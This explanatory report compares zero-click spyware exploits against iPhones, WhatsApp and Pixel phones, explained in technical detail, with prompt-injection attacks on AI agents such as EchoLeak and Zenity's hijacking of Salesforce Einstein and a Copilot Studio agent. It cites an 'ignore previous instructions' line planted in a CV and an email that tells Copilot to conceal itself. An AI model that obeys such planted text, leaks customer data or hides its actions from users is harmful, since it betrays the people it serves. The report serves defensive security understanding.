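# Zero-Click Phone Exploits as a Precedent for Attacks on Unattended AI Agents

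## What is a zero-click attack, and when is an attack on an AI agent one?

In a zero-click attack, the attacker sends a message and gets in when the victim's device or software processes it, without the victim opening, tapping or answering anything. The term became familiar through attacks on phones. From about 2019, makers of surveillance software broke into phones this way for government customers, through iMessage and WhatsApp. Security researchers have since applied the term to attacks on AI systems that read incoming email, support tickets or code comments. The AI attacks exploit different weaknesses from the phone attacks, and researchers do not always mean the same thing by "zero-click" when they speak of AI.

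### Flaws, exploits and the companies that sell them

A flaw is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its makers never intended. An exploit is a working method, usually code or specially built data, of using a flaw to take control of a system. Google Project Zero (2026), a team at Google that hunts for flaws in widely used software, described an attack on the Pixel 9 phone that began with a flaw in a Dolby audio decoder. After roughly three weeks of preparation, a team member found the flaw in under two days. Turning it into an exploit took about eight person-weeks. That exploit gave access only to the confined process that decodes audio, so the team spent another three weeks on an exploit for a second flaw, which gave access to the core of the operating system. A series of exploits that leads from the first message to control of the whole device is called a full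 chain.

A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed, or an exploit for such a flaw. The Dolby flaw remained a zero-day on Pixel phones until 5 January 2026, more than six months after Project Zero reported it to Dolby.

Governments can buy all this from spyware vendors, which sell packaged services for breaking into phones and monitoring them. The best-known vendor is NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells Pegasus. Beer and Groß of Project Zero, who analyzed one of NSO's exploits in 2021, described NSO's business as "access-as-a-service" for states that have no hacking capability of their own. Exploit brokers buy exploits from researchers and resell them, mostly to governments. Zerodium, a broker that published its price list, offered researchers more for zero-click exploits than for one-click exploits against the same phones.

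A one-click attack works only if the victim takes one step, typically opening a link. Beer and Groß recount that NSO's exploits once worked this way. In 2016, targets received text messages with links, and a target who ignored the link stayed safe. FORCEDENTRY, the exploit that Beer and Groß analysed, needed no such step, because iMessage started processing an attached image file well before it showed the message. The attacker needed only the target's phone number or Apple username.

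A system's attack surface is all the code or processing that an outsider's data can reach. A zero-click attack depends on the part that runs before the user touches anything, and convenience features tend to enlarge that part. For example, a stranger could reach the Dolby decoder because Google's Messages app transcribes incoming audio before the user interacts with it. Google Project Zero warns that the spread of AI features on phones could greatly increase the amount of code exposed in this way.

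### Why a language model can take text for an instruction

A large language model, the program behind today's AI assistants, takes in text and continues it. Suppose a company builds an email assistant on one. When a user asks for a summary of the week's mail, the software combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and the emails, some of them from strangers, into a single long text called the prompt. The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next token until it has written an answer.

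That procedure does not separate instructions from data. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. The developer meant the CV as data, but the model may still follow the hidden line because it only predicts the next token.

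Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes a similar problem in older telephone networks, which carried voices and control signals on the same channel, so a caller who whistled the right tone could control the switch. Moving the control signals to a separate channel fixed this, and became standard in the 1980s. Databases have a comparable fix, because a programmer can pass text in a form that the database engine will never run as a command. Language models have no equivalent. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to prioritize their instructions or by labeling outside text as data, but the underlying technology does not separate instructions from data, and David C thinks it very possible that there will never be a complete fix.

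Attacks that use this weakness are called prompt injection. In the direct form, the attacker types the instructions into the system. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) defines the indirect form as one in which the attacker places them in outside content that later enters the model's prompt, such as a web page, a document, an email or a database record. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) adds that this content enters during normal operation, so the attack doesn't require anyone to misuse the system.

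Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, point out that the user is the attacker in direct injection but the victim in indirect injection. They collected 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. The payloads arrived through emails, calendar invitations, shared documents, a web form for sales enquiries, and a ticket in Jira, which software teams use to track their work.

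The harm a payload can do depends on what the AI system can do. A payload can make a plain chatbot give its user a false answer. An agent is a model connected to tools, so it can search files, send email or run code, and a payload can affect which tool it uses and what values it passes to that tool. One of the worst results is exfiltration, the sending of stolen data to a place the attacker controls. An unattended agent starts work when a message or event arrives and acts with no person watching. For example, a company might connect an agent to its support address and let it read each email, look up the customer's account and reply.

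### How much the victim has to do

Attacks on phones and on AI systems can be set on one scale, from the most involvement by the victim to none.

| What the victim does | On a phone | With an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a link | Taps a link in a text message, and the web page attacks the phone | Follows a link whose address carries a prompt for the assistant |
| Opens a message | Opens an attachment that contains the exploit | Tells the assistant to read one particular document, which contains the payload |
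| Asks a routine question | No close equivalent | Asks about recent mail, and the assistant fetches the attacker's email with the rest |
| Nothing | The phone processes the file on arrival | The attacker's email sets off an unattended agent |

Links are still a route into AI products. In July 2026, *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported an ordinary one-click attack, in which a single phishing link could have let an outsider create malicious AI workers.

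An attack triggered by a user's routine question is a new case. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, demonstrated several examples at the Black Hat conference in August 2025. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes one in which an attacker submits a customer-service case through a company's public web form. Later, a sales representative asks Salesforce's assistant, Einstein, something like "What are my latest cases?" Einstein reads the planted case along with the genuine ones, follows the instructions in it and replaces the customers' email addresses with addresses the attacker controls. The representative did nothing careless, but without the question the planted instructions would have stayed unread in the database.

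Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack on a customer-service agent that worked without anyone asking it a question. The researchers built a slimmed-down replica of an agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had made with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Any incoming email could trigger the replica. Seconds after the researchers sent an email containing a payload, the agent emailed back the contents of an internal file. Another email got it to send dozens of customer records. Because this was a vendor's test on a replica, it doesn't show how often criminals do the same, but it does show that an agent set up this way could be made to leak data by email alone. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour, rated the problem critical and issued a fix in April 2025.

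### Two meanings of "zero-click"

Researchers and vendors use "zero-click" both for attacks that depend on a user making a routine request and for attacks that need no user action. *Pwn the Enterprise*, the speakers' account of the Black Hat demonstrations, lists four "0click" compromises. Only the one against Copilot Studio runs without a user. The other three require someone to send ChatGPT a request, ask Einstein about open cases, or point the coding tool Cursor at a list of Jira tickets.

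The post defines a one-click attack as one where the user takes a single ill-advised action, and a zero-click attack as one where the user can do nothing tangible in self-defence. The label therefore depends on whether the user made a mistake, regardless of who started the system. An attack on Google's Gemini also begins with a request to summarise email, but the post calls it one-click because the hijacked assistant then has to talk the user into a bad decision, such as following a phishing link. However, Zenity Labs' website announcement of the same research defines "0click" as "no user interaction", which does not fit three of the four cases.

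The best-known example has the same ambiguity. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, that let an outsider steal internal data by sending one email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, call it the first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production system. Yet the attack they describe assumes a victim who at least occasionally asks Copilot for something, such as a summary of recent emails, and they don't count that request as a click. The only version they don't call zero-click is an earlier one in which the victim would also have had to click a link in Copilot's answer.

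Aim Labs discovered the flaw, and its *EchoLeak* argues that the attack is zero-click because it does not rely on specific user behaviour. Earlier attacks had needed the user to direct a chatbot to the malicious content, or had sharply limited what the attacker could take. The distinction is real, but the attack still involves some user interaction. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* describes it more carefully than most, as working "without (almost) any user interaction".

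The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the security industry's standard for rating how serious a flaw is, includes a measure of user interaction. CERT/CC's *User Interaction* distinguishes flaws that can be exploited "solely at the will of the attacker" from those that require the participation of another user or a process which that user started. Read literally, this second category includes attacks that depend on a user asking Copilot a question. But the official record of EchoLeak, reproduced in Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), gives the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and lists user interaction as "none". The version used for that score offered only one alternative, "required". A newer version adds "passive", for limited and involuntary involvement, which seems to describe EchoLeak better than "none" or "required".

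Beer and Groß wrote that a zero-click attack needs no interaction and that the only way to prevent one is not to use the device. On phones both statements are true, so nobody had to choose which one defines the term. With an AI assistant, an attack can require some interaction and still be almost impossible to prevent without giving up the assistant. From the victim's side, that may be enough to justify calling it zero-click.

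An attacker who depends on a routine question has to wait for someone to ask it, and the question must be one for which the system fetches the planted message. Brodt and colleagues note that a payload stored in a document or email becomes active again only when it is relevant to a query. A person then reads the answer and might notice something wrong, which is presumably why the EchoLeak email told Copilot not to mention the email. An attacker who writes to an unattended agent chooses when to attack and doesn't have to deceive a reader. Only this case matches the phone meaning of zero-click, so a comparison with the phone market has to rest on it.

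Press reports do not always give enough detail to classify an attack. In September 2026, *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) described a set of weaknesses that Zenity had named SalesBleed. An attacker could put a payload into a public sales-enquiry form, and a Salesforce agent that later processed the record would leak company names and deal sizes. According to the article, the attack needed no interaction from the victim, and "normal agent operation did the rest". But one of the listed conditions is an agent that displays links or images in a user interface, which suggests an employee at a screen. Where SalesBleed belongs on the scale depends on whether an employee's request or the new record itself triggered the agent, which remains unclear.

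### The question the phone history raises

Governments paid heavily to develop phone attacks that work without the user clicking anything. It is unclear whether attackers will now pay to develop payloads for AI agents that never needed a click.

Phone users could normally choose whether to follow a link. To remove that choice, spyware vendors had to find flaws in the code that runs before a message appears, then build exploits that worked there unseen. An unattended agent's operator has already removed the choice by connecting the agent to an inbox and letting it act alone, so the attacker doesn't need to do that engineering. Zero-click attacks may be just as desirable against agents as against phones, but if the high prices for phone exploits mainly reflected the engineering, they are a poor guide to what attackers will pay for attacks on agents. Attackers would then spend money on payloads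 only for some other quality that is hard to get, such as working reliably against an agent they cannot see, or continuing to work after defenders change their filters.

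## How did the iMessage and WhatsApp zero-click attacks work?

Outsiders understand FORCEDENTRY better than any other zero-click phone attack because investigators recovered the files that carried it. Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues (2021) describe the recovery in *FORCEDENTRY*. They work at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital spying on activists and journalists. In March 2021 they examined a Saudi activist's phone and found traces of NSO's Pegasus spyware. Months later they went back to a backup of the phone and noticed 31 files with names ending in ".gif", all sent just before the infection. Twenty-seven were actually copies of one tiny Photoshop file, and each copy had crashed the program that handled it. The other four were PDFs.

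Citizen Lab sent the files to Apple on 7 September 2021, and Apple released a fix six days later. Citizen Lab believes NSO had been using the exploit since at least February. It attributed the exploit to NSO because of two traces. The spyware left a half-deleted entry in a file that records data use, an error Citizen Lab had seen only with Pegasus. The spyware also ran under a process name that had appeared in a 2020 attack on an Al Jazeera journalist. Citizen Lab had not published that name at the time, so an imitator was unlikely to have copied it.

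### A picture that the phone opened on its own

A parser is code that reads a file and interprets its contents. Each file format needs its own parser, and FORCEDENTRY began by getting a file to one that should never have received it.

Apple wanted GIFs to loop forever in iMessage. So before iMessage showed a message with a file ending in ".gif", a background program named IMTranscoderAgent made a copy of the file with the loop setting changed. The name of the function involved suggests that Apple's programmers probably meant only to copy the file and edit that setting, but the function redrew the image and saved the result, which required parsing the image first.

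iMessage processed GIFs with ImageIO, Apple's general library for reading pictures. ImageIO identifies a file's format from its contents and ignores its extension. A stranger could therefore send a file in any of more than 20 formats, label it ".gif", and the phone would parse it without any action by the user. Beer and Groß estimate that this exposed hundreds of thousands of lines of code, some of it for very obscure formats. The parsing also took place outside BlastDoor, the tightly restricted process that Apple introduced with iOS 14 to handle incoming messages.

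NSO used the trick to reach the PDF parser. PDFs had been a popular target about a decade earlier, partly because they can contain JavaScript programs, and a reliable exploit is much easier to write if the attacker can run a program on the victim's device. Apple's parser did not seem to run JavaScript, so NSO had to find something else in the PDF format that would let it run a program.

### A total that rolled over

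A PDF can contain images compressed with JBIG2, a method from the late 1990s for black-and-white scans of text. Office scanners used it to make very small files. A JBIG2 file stores each shape once, such as the letter "e", and lists the places where it occurs, instead of storing every dot on the page. The file is in effect a list of drawing commands, which the phone's decoder runs once, in order, to draw on a canvas in memory. Scanned copies of the same letter differ slightly, so the format also has commands that correct a shape by combining it with a stored pattern, dot by dot. The attack uses these correction commands at a later stage.

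Apple had taken its JBIG2 decoder from Xpdf, an open-source program. Before drawing a block of text, the decoder added up how many shapes the text might use so that it could reserve enough memory to list them. It kept the total in a 32-bit number, which can hold values up to about 4.3 billion and then starts again from zero. NSO's file pushed the total past this limit, causing an integer overflow that left the decoder with a small total. The decoder therefore reserved too little memory, and when it began writing the full list, it ran past the end of the reserved space into memory that held other data.

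The decoder would have written more than 32 gigabytes and crashed, but NSO prevented this by arranging memory in advance. The first entries to spill over landed on another list, which the decoder was using to find the shapes. The remaining items in the damaged list then failed the decoder's check for sets of shapes, so it skipped them and stopped writing after a few entries.

### A canvas without edges

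The decoder stored its record of the page it was drawing, including the page's height, just beyond the damaged list. The overflow replaced the height with a huge number. The decoder uses the height to keep its drawing within the page, so it then accepted commands to draw far below the bottom edge.

A phone's memory is like a long row of numbered cells, and the canvas takes up only one stretch of it. A dot drawn past the end of the canvas changes a cell that belongs to something else. NSO's commands could reach the page record this way and overwrite the width and height stored there. After that, they could read and change memory at any chosen distance from the canvas.

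### A computer made of drawing commands

An attacker who can change a phone's memory still needs to know which part to change. To make this hard, phones load programs at different addresses each time. In a web browser, an attacker can use JavaScript to search memory and calculate the right address. JBIG2 has no scripting language, and its decoder reads the file in a single pass, so the attacker cannot look at the phone's memory halfway through and send a better command.

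NSO solved this by building a computer out of the correction commands. Each command combines two dots, black or white, into one by a fixed rule. Under the AND rule, the result is black only if both dots are black. Under XOR, it is black only if the two differ, so combining any dot with a black one flips its colour. An AND followed by a flip is a NAND, and engineers can build any digital circuit from NANDs alone. These rules normally tidy up letters on a page, but once the canvas had no edges, NSO could apply them to any ones and zeros in memory.

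The file used more than 70,000 commands to build a small virtual computer that could store, add and compare numbers. This computer then searched the phone's memory and did the arithmetic that the rest of the attack needed. It was slower than JavaScript, but it could compute the same things.

Beer and Groß rated the exploit among the most technically sophisticated they had ever seen, and thought NSO's abilities were comparable to those of a handful of states. Much of that skill went into making a program written only to draw pictures carry out an attacker's instructions. An attacker who plants text for a language model doesn't need this step, because the model already acts on text.

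### Out of the sandbox

All this took place in IMTranscoderAgent, which ran in a sandbox, a set of operating-system rules that limit which files and services a program can use. NSO had to escape the sandbox to take over the phone. In a second article, Beer and Groß traced the escape, which involved no further memory errors.

The machine built from drawing commands served only to make the phone run a script stored inside the image. NSO had written the script in a small query language that Apple provides for filtering lists, such as picking out all the names that begin with "t". In about 2007 Apple had extended the language so that a query could call almost any function in the system's software, which effectively made it a programming language. NSO's script found and deleted the ".gif" file that had delivered it.

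It then passed a second script to CommCenter, a telephony program that IMTranscoderAgent had permission to contact. As a safeguard, Apple keeps a query from another program disabled until the receiving program approves it, and the part of CommCenter that received this query would never have approved it. NSO got around this with two types of object it found in Apple's PrototypeTools library. The first approves any query attached to it as soon as a program unpacks the object, and the second then runs the query. CommCenter had not loaded PrototypeTools, so NSO put a speech-synthesis voice at the front of the message. Unpacking the voice made CommCenter load a series of other libraries, including PrototypeTools.

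Inside CommCenter, the second script sent the phone's model and exact software version to a server, then downloaded, decrypted and ran the next stage. Beer and Groß could not follow the attack any further. They found it hard to separate the features from the flaws, and noted that even the newest protections against memory errors had no effect on the sandbox escape. In this respect, the escape resembles an attack on an AI agent more than the first stage does, because a hijacked agent also uses tools that work exactly as intended, but for the attacker's purposes.

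### Other ways in through iMessage

The looping GIF was one of several ways to attack an iPhone through iMessage. In 2019 Groß showed that a single memory flaw was enough to take over an iPhone running iOS 12.4 remotely, without the user doing anything. The attack needed only the target's phone number or email address and took a few minutes.

An iMessage can carry packed data, which the phone unpacks into objects that its programs can use. The flaw arose because one object could refer to another that the phone had not finished building. Groß's message contained two lookup tables that referred to each other. Partway through building the first table, the phone had to build and check the second, and the check required a lookup in the first. The first table was still empty, and the phone had not yet verified its length, which the attacker had chosen. The phone therefore looked for an entry that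 did not exist, at a place in memory that the attacker had largely chosen, and treated whatever was there as a genuine object. Groß used this flaw twice, first to find out where things were in memory and then to run code.

Two programs on the phone unpacked such data. One, imagent, ran in a sandbox and could crash and restart without any visible sign. The other, SpringBoard, which manages the home screen, had no sandbox, but crashing it turned the screen black for a few seconds, which a user might notice. A successful attack showed nothing on screen and gave access to files, passwords, messages, the microphone and the camera. Groß made his published exploit display several notifications during the attack so that unskilled people could not use it unseen. Apple had already blocked this method of attack in August 2019.

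NSO had an iMessage exploit called KISMET in 2020. Marczak and colleagues suspect that BlastDoor blocked it and that NSO developed FORCEDENTRY in response.

In September 2023 Citizen Lab reported another NSO exploit, BLASTPASS, used against an employee of a Washington-based civil society organisation. It worked against the then-latest version of iOS. The attackers sent a Wallet pass, the kind of file that holds a boarding pass or concert ticket. Beer, in *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit*, found two images in it with names ending in ".png", but one was a WebP and the other a TIFF. As with the false GIF, the phone ignored the names and parsed both.

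The flaw was in the parser for WebP images. To decompress an image, the parser builds a set of tables in a memory buffer that is certain to be large enough only if the tables are valid. It checked their validity after building them, so invalid tables could make it write past the end of the buffer. This gave the attackers little control, because the overflow wrote just four bytes, whose value they could hardly vary, and the parser then detected the error and stopped reading the file.

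NSO made up for this by arranging the phone's memory in advance. The picture itself took up about one kilobyte. Almost all of the remaining 5.5 megabytes sat in a field meant for camera makers' notes, and parsing that field made the phone reserve nearly half a million pieces of memory in an order that NSO had planned. As a result, the four bytes overwrote the phone's record of the size of one of those pieces, changing it from 3 blocks to 39, so that the piece now overlapped its neighbours. The phone then parsed the TIFF, and some of the TIFF's data went into the overlapping space, where it altered a stored address to point to a fake object. When the phone tried to dispose of the fake object, it began running functions that NSO had chosen. The attackers sent a Wallet pass, even though iMessage also accepts plain WebP images, because they needed the phone to parse two images in a row.

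The BLASTPASS file contained memory addresses that were correct for the target phone at the time of the attack, so the exploit did not need a computer made of image commands. Beer's working theory is that the attackers obtained the addresses beforehand through HomeKit, Apple's system for controlling household devices, but he calls that part of the attack mostly a mystery.

An early theory was that the Wallet pass caused the images to be parsed outside BlastDoor. Beer's tests and first set of crash logs contradicted this, although two later logs showed that a route outside BlastDoor also existed. An attack that began inside BlastDoor still had to escape it, and Beer thinks an encrypted later stage very likely contained a way to do so. The key to that stage arrived in a separate iMessage, which he and a colleague could not recover.

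### Ways in through WhatsApp

In 2019, NSO exploited a flaw in WhatsApp's calling feature. Marczak and colleagues report that it attacked more than 1,400 phones in the two weeks that were monitored. WhatsApp sued NSO over the attacks. FORCEDENTRY was discovered on one activist's phone, but the WhatsApp figure gives an idea of how many phones a single exploit can be used against.

A 2025 attack combined a flaw in WhatsApp with one in Apple's software. WhatsApp lets people use one account on several linked devices, which exchange messages to stay synchronised. WhatsApp (2025) disclosed that its iPhone and Mac apps had not fully checked whether the sender of such a message was authorised to send it. A stranger could therefore make someone else's device process content from any web address. According to *DNGerousLINK*, a talk organised by Germany's Chaos Computer Club (CCC), the attackers used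 this flaw to load a web page containing a malicious image in DNG, a format for unprocessed camera photographs.

The image exploited a flaw in ImageIO, the library through which FORCEDENTRY had reached the PDF parser. A DNG image records how many colour values each pixel has, and the compressed picture stored inside it records the number again. According to hackyboiz's *ImageIO* (2025), when the two numbers differed, Apple's code ran its loop too many times and wrote past the end of the memory it had reserved.

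Apple's *About the security content of iOS 18.6.2 and iPadOS 18.6.2* (2025) mentions a report that attackers may have used the image flaw against "specific targeted individuals", and WhatsApp assessed that they may have combined it with the flaw in its own app. SC Media's *WhatsApp zero-day chained with Apple OS flaw to target Apple users* cites Donncha Ó Cearbhaill of Amnesty International, who reported that attackers had combined the two flaws in zero-click attacks. Outside researchers soon worked out the Apple flaw themselves, and the security company Quarkslab reports that one of them published a working demonstration.

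iMessage accepts images from strangers and parses them on arrival, so NSO needed no exploit to get that far. On WhatsApp the attackers had to find a separate flaw before a stranger's image could reach the parser without a tap.

### AI features that read messages first

In the iMessage attacks, phones processed messages before the user opened them, in order to loop an animation or preview a ticket. AI features add new reasons to process messages early. The clearest example is the Pixel 9 attack, which reached a Dolby audio decoder through automatic transcription (Project Zero, 2026).

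Google's Messages app transcribes an attachment using whichever decoder fits the format. This includes Dolby audio, which genuine messages almost never contain. Google Project Zero points out that Android phones have no software for producing Dolby audio and that it is mainly used in films and television.

The flaw was another integer overflow. A Dolby file can contain blocks of extra information, each with a stated length, and the format sets no upper limit on that length. Before reserving memory, the decoder rounded the length up to a multiple of eight. If the length was just below the largest number the phone can represent, the rounded value wrapped around to nearly zero, so the decoder reserved a tiny space and copied the data into it anyway. Overflows of this kind often write so much data that the program crashes at once. Here the copying stopped when the supplied data ran out, so the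 attacker could control exactly how far it wrote past the end of the reserved space.

Like BLASTPASS, the exploit needed the phone to parse several files in turn. Transcription also allowed this, because the phone decodes all the audio attachments in a message one after another. The exploit also depended on guessing one digit of a memory address, which succeeded about one time in sixteen. A wrong guess only made the decoder crash and restart after roughly three seconds, so an attacker could keep sending the message until it worked. Project Zero expected this to take 24 seconds on average.

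The second flaw in the Pixel 9 attack, which led from the decoder to the core of the operating system, was in a driver, the code that operates a piece of hardware. The Pixel 10 did not have that driver. Project Zero (2026) reports that two researchers spent two hours examining another driver, for a video chip, and found a flaw that was even easier to exploit. The driver let a program access the chip's controls through memory, but did not limit how much memory the program could request. A program that requested enough could also read and change the core of the operating system, which on Pixel phones is always the same distance from the controls in memory. This took five lines of code, and the researchers wrote the full exploit in less than a day. Adapting the Dolby exploit mostly meant updating addresses. Google fixed the driver flaw in February 2026.

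Both Pixel attacks were researchers' demonstrations, but real attackers have targeted an AI feature on Samsung phones. Project Zero (2025) analysed malicious images that appeared between July 2024 and February 2025 on VirusTotal, a site for checking suspicious files. The file names suggested that the images had arrived through WhatsApp. They were DNG images with JPEG file extensions. A DNG image can include processing instructions, for example to correct lens distortion. A normal one has only a handful, but the image that Project Zero describes had thousands. Some of these applied to colour layers numbered above 5,000, although the image had only three layers. Samsung's image library did not check that the layers existed, so each of these instructions changed memory outside the image at a location the attacker had chosen, much as NSO's drawing commands had done in FORCEDENTRY.

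The exploit was built to run in a background service that periodically scans the pictures on the phone to provide AI-powered features to Samsung's own apps. Once the image was on the phone, the owner didn't have to open it. But WhatsApp is designed not to download pictures automatically from people the user doesn't trust, so the target would normally have had to tap the image once to download it. Project Zero had no evidence that the attackers knew a way around this, and without one it was a one-click attack rather than a zero-click attack.

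### Four conditions that the attacks share

Each of the zero-click attacks depended on the same four conditions. Anyone with the target's phone number or address could send data to the phone. The phone parsed that data without any action by the user. The parser was complex enough to contain an unpatched flaw. The parser also had privileges useful to an attacker, or a way to reach them.

| Attack | What the attacker sent | Why the phone processed it unasked | Where the parsing flaw was |
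|---|---|---|---|
| iOS 12.4 demonstration, 2019 | An iMessage with packed data | To unpack the message before showing it | Code that rebuilds objects |
| FORCEDENTRY, 2021 | A PDF named as a GIF | To make an animation loop | JBIG2 decoder |
| BLASTPASS, 2023 | A Wallet pass with misnamed images | To prepare a preview of the pass | WebP decoder |
| WhatsApp and Apple chain, 2025 | A false synchronisation message | To keep linked devices up to date | DNG decoder |
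| Pixel 9 demonstration, 2026 | Audio attachments | To transcribe speech | Dolby decoder |

Attackers could deliver their messages easily because messaging services are built to accept messages from people the user may not know. Groß sent his specially built iMessages from the ordinary Messages app on a Mac, using a tool that replaced the contents of each message on its way out. Attackers could also tolerate failure, as some of the crash logs that Beer studied came from failed BLASTPASS attempts.

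The automatic parsing often exposed far more code than the feature required. A feature for looping GIFs gave strangers access to a decoder for office scans, and one for transcribing speech exposed a decoder for film soundtracks. Jurczyk (2020) found a similar case in Qmage, Samsung's own little-known image format, whose decoder had been in every Samsung phone since late 2014. Jurczyk reported many crashes in the decoder in January 2020, then built a zero-click attack that arrived by MMS, the picture version of a text message.

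The flaws were mostly simple. In FORCEDENTRY and the Pixel 9 attack, a number exceeded its maximum and wrapped around, and in others the code failed to check a value before using it. It was harder to turn such a mistake into control of the phone without seeing its memory or getting any help from the user. NSO needed its 70,000 drawing commands and half a million carefully ordered pieces of memory to do this.

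How much an attacker gained at that point depended on the parser's privileges. Groß's attack ran code outside any sandbox, so it could immediately access the user's messages and microphone. FORCEDENTRY and BLASTPASS began in programs with far fewer privileges, and NSO had to escape each program's restrictions before it could take over the phone. An unattended agent is more like the phone in Groß's attack, because an attacker who takes control of it immediately gets its access to mail or customer records.

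## Why did spyware makers move from links to zero-click attacks, and what did it cost them?

On 10 August 2016, Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, received a text message with a link promising "new secrets" about detainees tortured in the country's prisons. A similar message with a link arrived the next day. Attackers had been sending Mansoor spyware since 2011, and in 2012 a Word document had infected his laptop. He forwarded both messages to Citizen Lab without clicking the links.

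Citizen Lab's *The Million Dollar Dissident* (2016) describes what happened when the lab's researchers typed a link into their own iPhone, which ran the same version of iOS as Mansoor's. The browser showed a blank page and closed after about ten seconds, while the phone downloaded software in the background. The researchers captured the software, NSO's Pegasus, and the full chain of three zero-day exploits that installed it. The first exploit took over the browser, the second located the core of the operating system in memory, and the third took control of it.

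Apple fixed the flaws about ten days after the researchers reported them, and the chain stopped working on every iPhone that installed the update. The report's title refers to the $1 million that the broker Zerodium had paid for a similar chain in November 2015. How much NSO spent on the chain is unknown.

### Refusal and discovery

When an attack depends on a click, the target may refuse to click, and the attacker loses that one target. The target may also show the link to someone who can study it, and the attacker can then lose the ability to use the exploit against anyone.

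If a target only ignores a link, the attacker loses little, because they can try again with better bait. The Mexican journalist Rafael Cabrera received fake news alerts, a fake warning about his Facebook account, a fake phone bill and a message of sexual taunts, all with links to what appeared to be NSO's servers. But each attempt gives a suspicious target another link to pass on.

Spyware operators seem to have understood this. Citizen Lab had noticed that operators of similar systems disabled links after one click or a short time, perhaps to keep researchers from getting the exploit. Before Mansoor's messages arrived, its researchers had found several links on Twitter to the same network of servers, but none worked. Cabrera's links, which were months old when the researchers tried them, also failed. Mansoor's link was still live, presumably because he had forwarded it quickly and nobody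 had opened it.

Links also exposed information about the attackers' other operations. Citizen Lab had already found 237 servers in the network, many with web addresses that imitated news organisations, delivery companies or the Red Cross. An address has to look plausible to its target, so an investigator can use it to infer where the target lives. When an address suggested a particular country, it was usually the UAE or Mexico.

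NSO had wanted to avoid the click well before 2016. It offered customers both a one-click and a zero-click method, according to a product document that appears to date from December 2013 and was found in the leaked emails of a rival vendor, Hacking Team. The zero-click method used a special kind of text message that made the phone open a link by itself. The link led to the same sort of malicious web page as the one-click method, so NSO needed little extra engineering to remove the click. Newer phones then began to ignore or restrict these messages, and phone networks could block them. After that, removing the click took much harder engineering, as in FORCEDENTRY.

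The same document told customers that keeping the target unsuspecting mattered more than keeping the spyware running. So the Mansoor case did not give NSO the idea of zero-click attacks, though it showed how much NSO could lose from a single link. Swift (2025) reported in *WhatsApp lawyers press NSO executives on deployment of 'invisible' Pegasus spyware* that by 2025 NSO's executives had acknowledged in court that the financial value of Pegasus depended on installing it without a click.

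### Three methods of attack through WhatsApp

WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO, filed on 29 October 2019, produced the most detailed public record of what the company invested. According to WhatsApp and Meta's *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Permanent Injunction* (2025), NSO took WhatsApp's code apart and built a modified version of the app, which it called the WhatsApp Installation Server. NSO used it to send messages containing hidden malicious code through WhatsApp's own servers.

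Citing another of WhatsApp's filings, the trade publication CyberScoop described three successive NSO attack methods. WhatsApp disabled the first, Heaven, in 2018. NSO admitted that the second, Eden, was behind the attacks at issue in the lawsuit. WhatsApp detected and stopped those attacks in May 2019. NSO then developed a third, Erised, and used it until at least May 2020, about half a year after WhatsApp sued.

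Erised may have lasted beyond the last confirmed date, which is also where the documents end. The court had ordered NSO to produce documents only for the period from 29 April 2018 to 10 May 2020. In June 2020 NSO asked the court to dismiss WhatsApp's request for an injunction, arguing that it had not attacked WhatsApp's servers since 13 May 2019.

CTech's *Inside NSO's WhatsApp hack* counts 1,223 targets in 51 countries, based on documents from the case. The court's figure is about 1,400, and it is unclear why the two differ. Neither figure covers all of NSO's work. Satter, who reported on the trial for Reuters, wrote that NSO's head of research, Tamir Gazneli, testified to break-ins on thousands of devices between 2018 and 2020.

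Meta's *Winning the Fight Against Spyware Merchant NSO* (2025) states that NSO admitted spending tens of millions of dollars a year on developing ways to install its spyware. Meta was NSO's opponent in court, but NSO made the admission at the trial. The sum covers browsers and operating systems as well as messaging apps, so only part of it went on WhatsApp. It also includes one-click methods, and no public figure separates their cost from that of zero-click ones.

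Gazneli testified that NSO developed the WhatsApp methods using capital from Francisco Partners, the American private equity firm that owned it until February 2019. He also testified that NSO's executives briefed the firm on their progress, according to The Record's *Testimony from NSO Group raises questions about its culpability for spyware abuses*.

### What governments paid

A government customer did not need to know how any of these methods worked. According to a former employee of NSO's American affiliate, the customer entered a phone number and pressed "Install", and the system then installed the spyware automatically. Customers paid for a service that NSO maintained, including the accounts and servers behind it.

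The main published sums come from the lawsuit:

| What the money was for | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One-year licence to use the WhatsApp methods | Up to $6.8 million | Damages expert, quoted in WhatsApp's filing |
| Standard price for European governments, 2018–2020, covering 15 devices at a time | $7 million | Testimony of an NSO vice-president |
| Permission to attack phones outside the customer's country | About $1 million or $2 million extra | The same testimony |
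| Total paid by the CIA and FBI | $7.6 million | Court records |
| NSO's revenue from WhatsApp licences in 2019 | At least $31 million | Damages expert, quoted in WhatsApp's filing |

The Record reported the first and last figures, and Satter reported the other three. The two main prices, $6.8 million and $7 million, come from different witnesses and roughly agree, which makes both more credible. CTech's headline puts NSO's profit from the WhatsApp flaw at $40 million. This is hard to reconcile with revenue of $31 million unless the profit covers a longer period or the true revenue was well above the expert's minimum.

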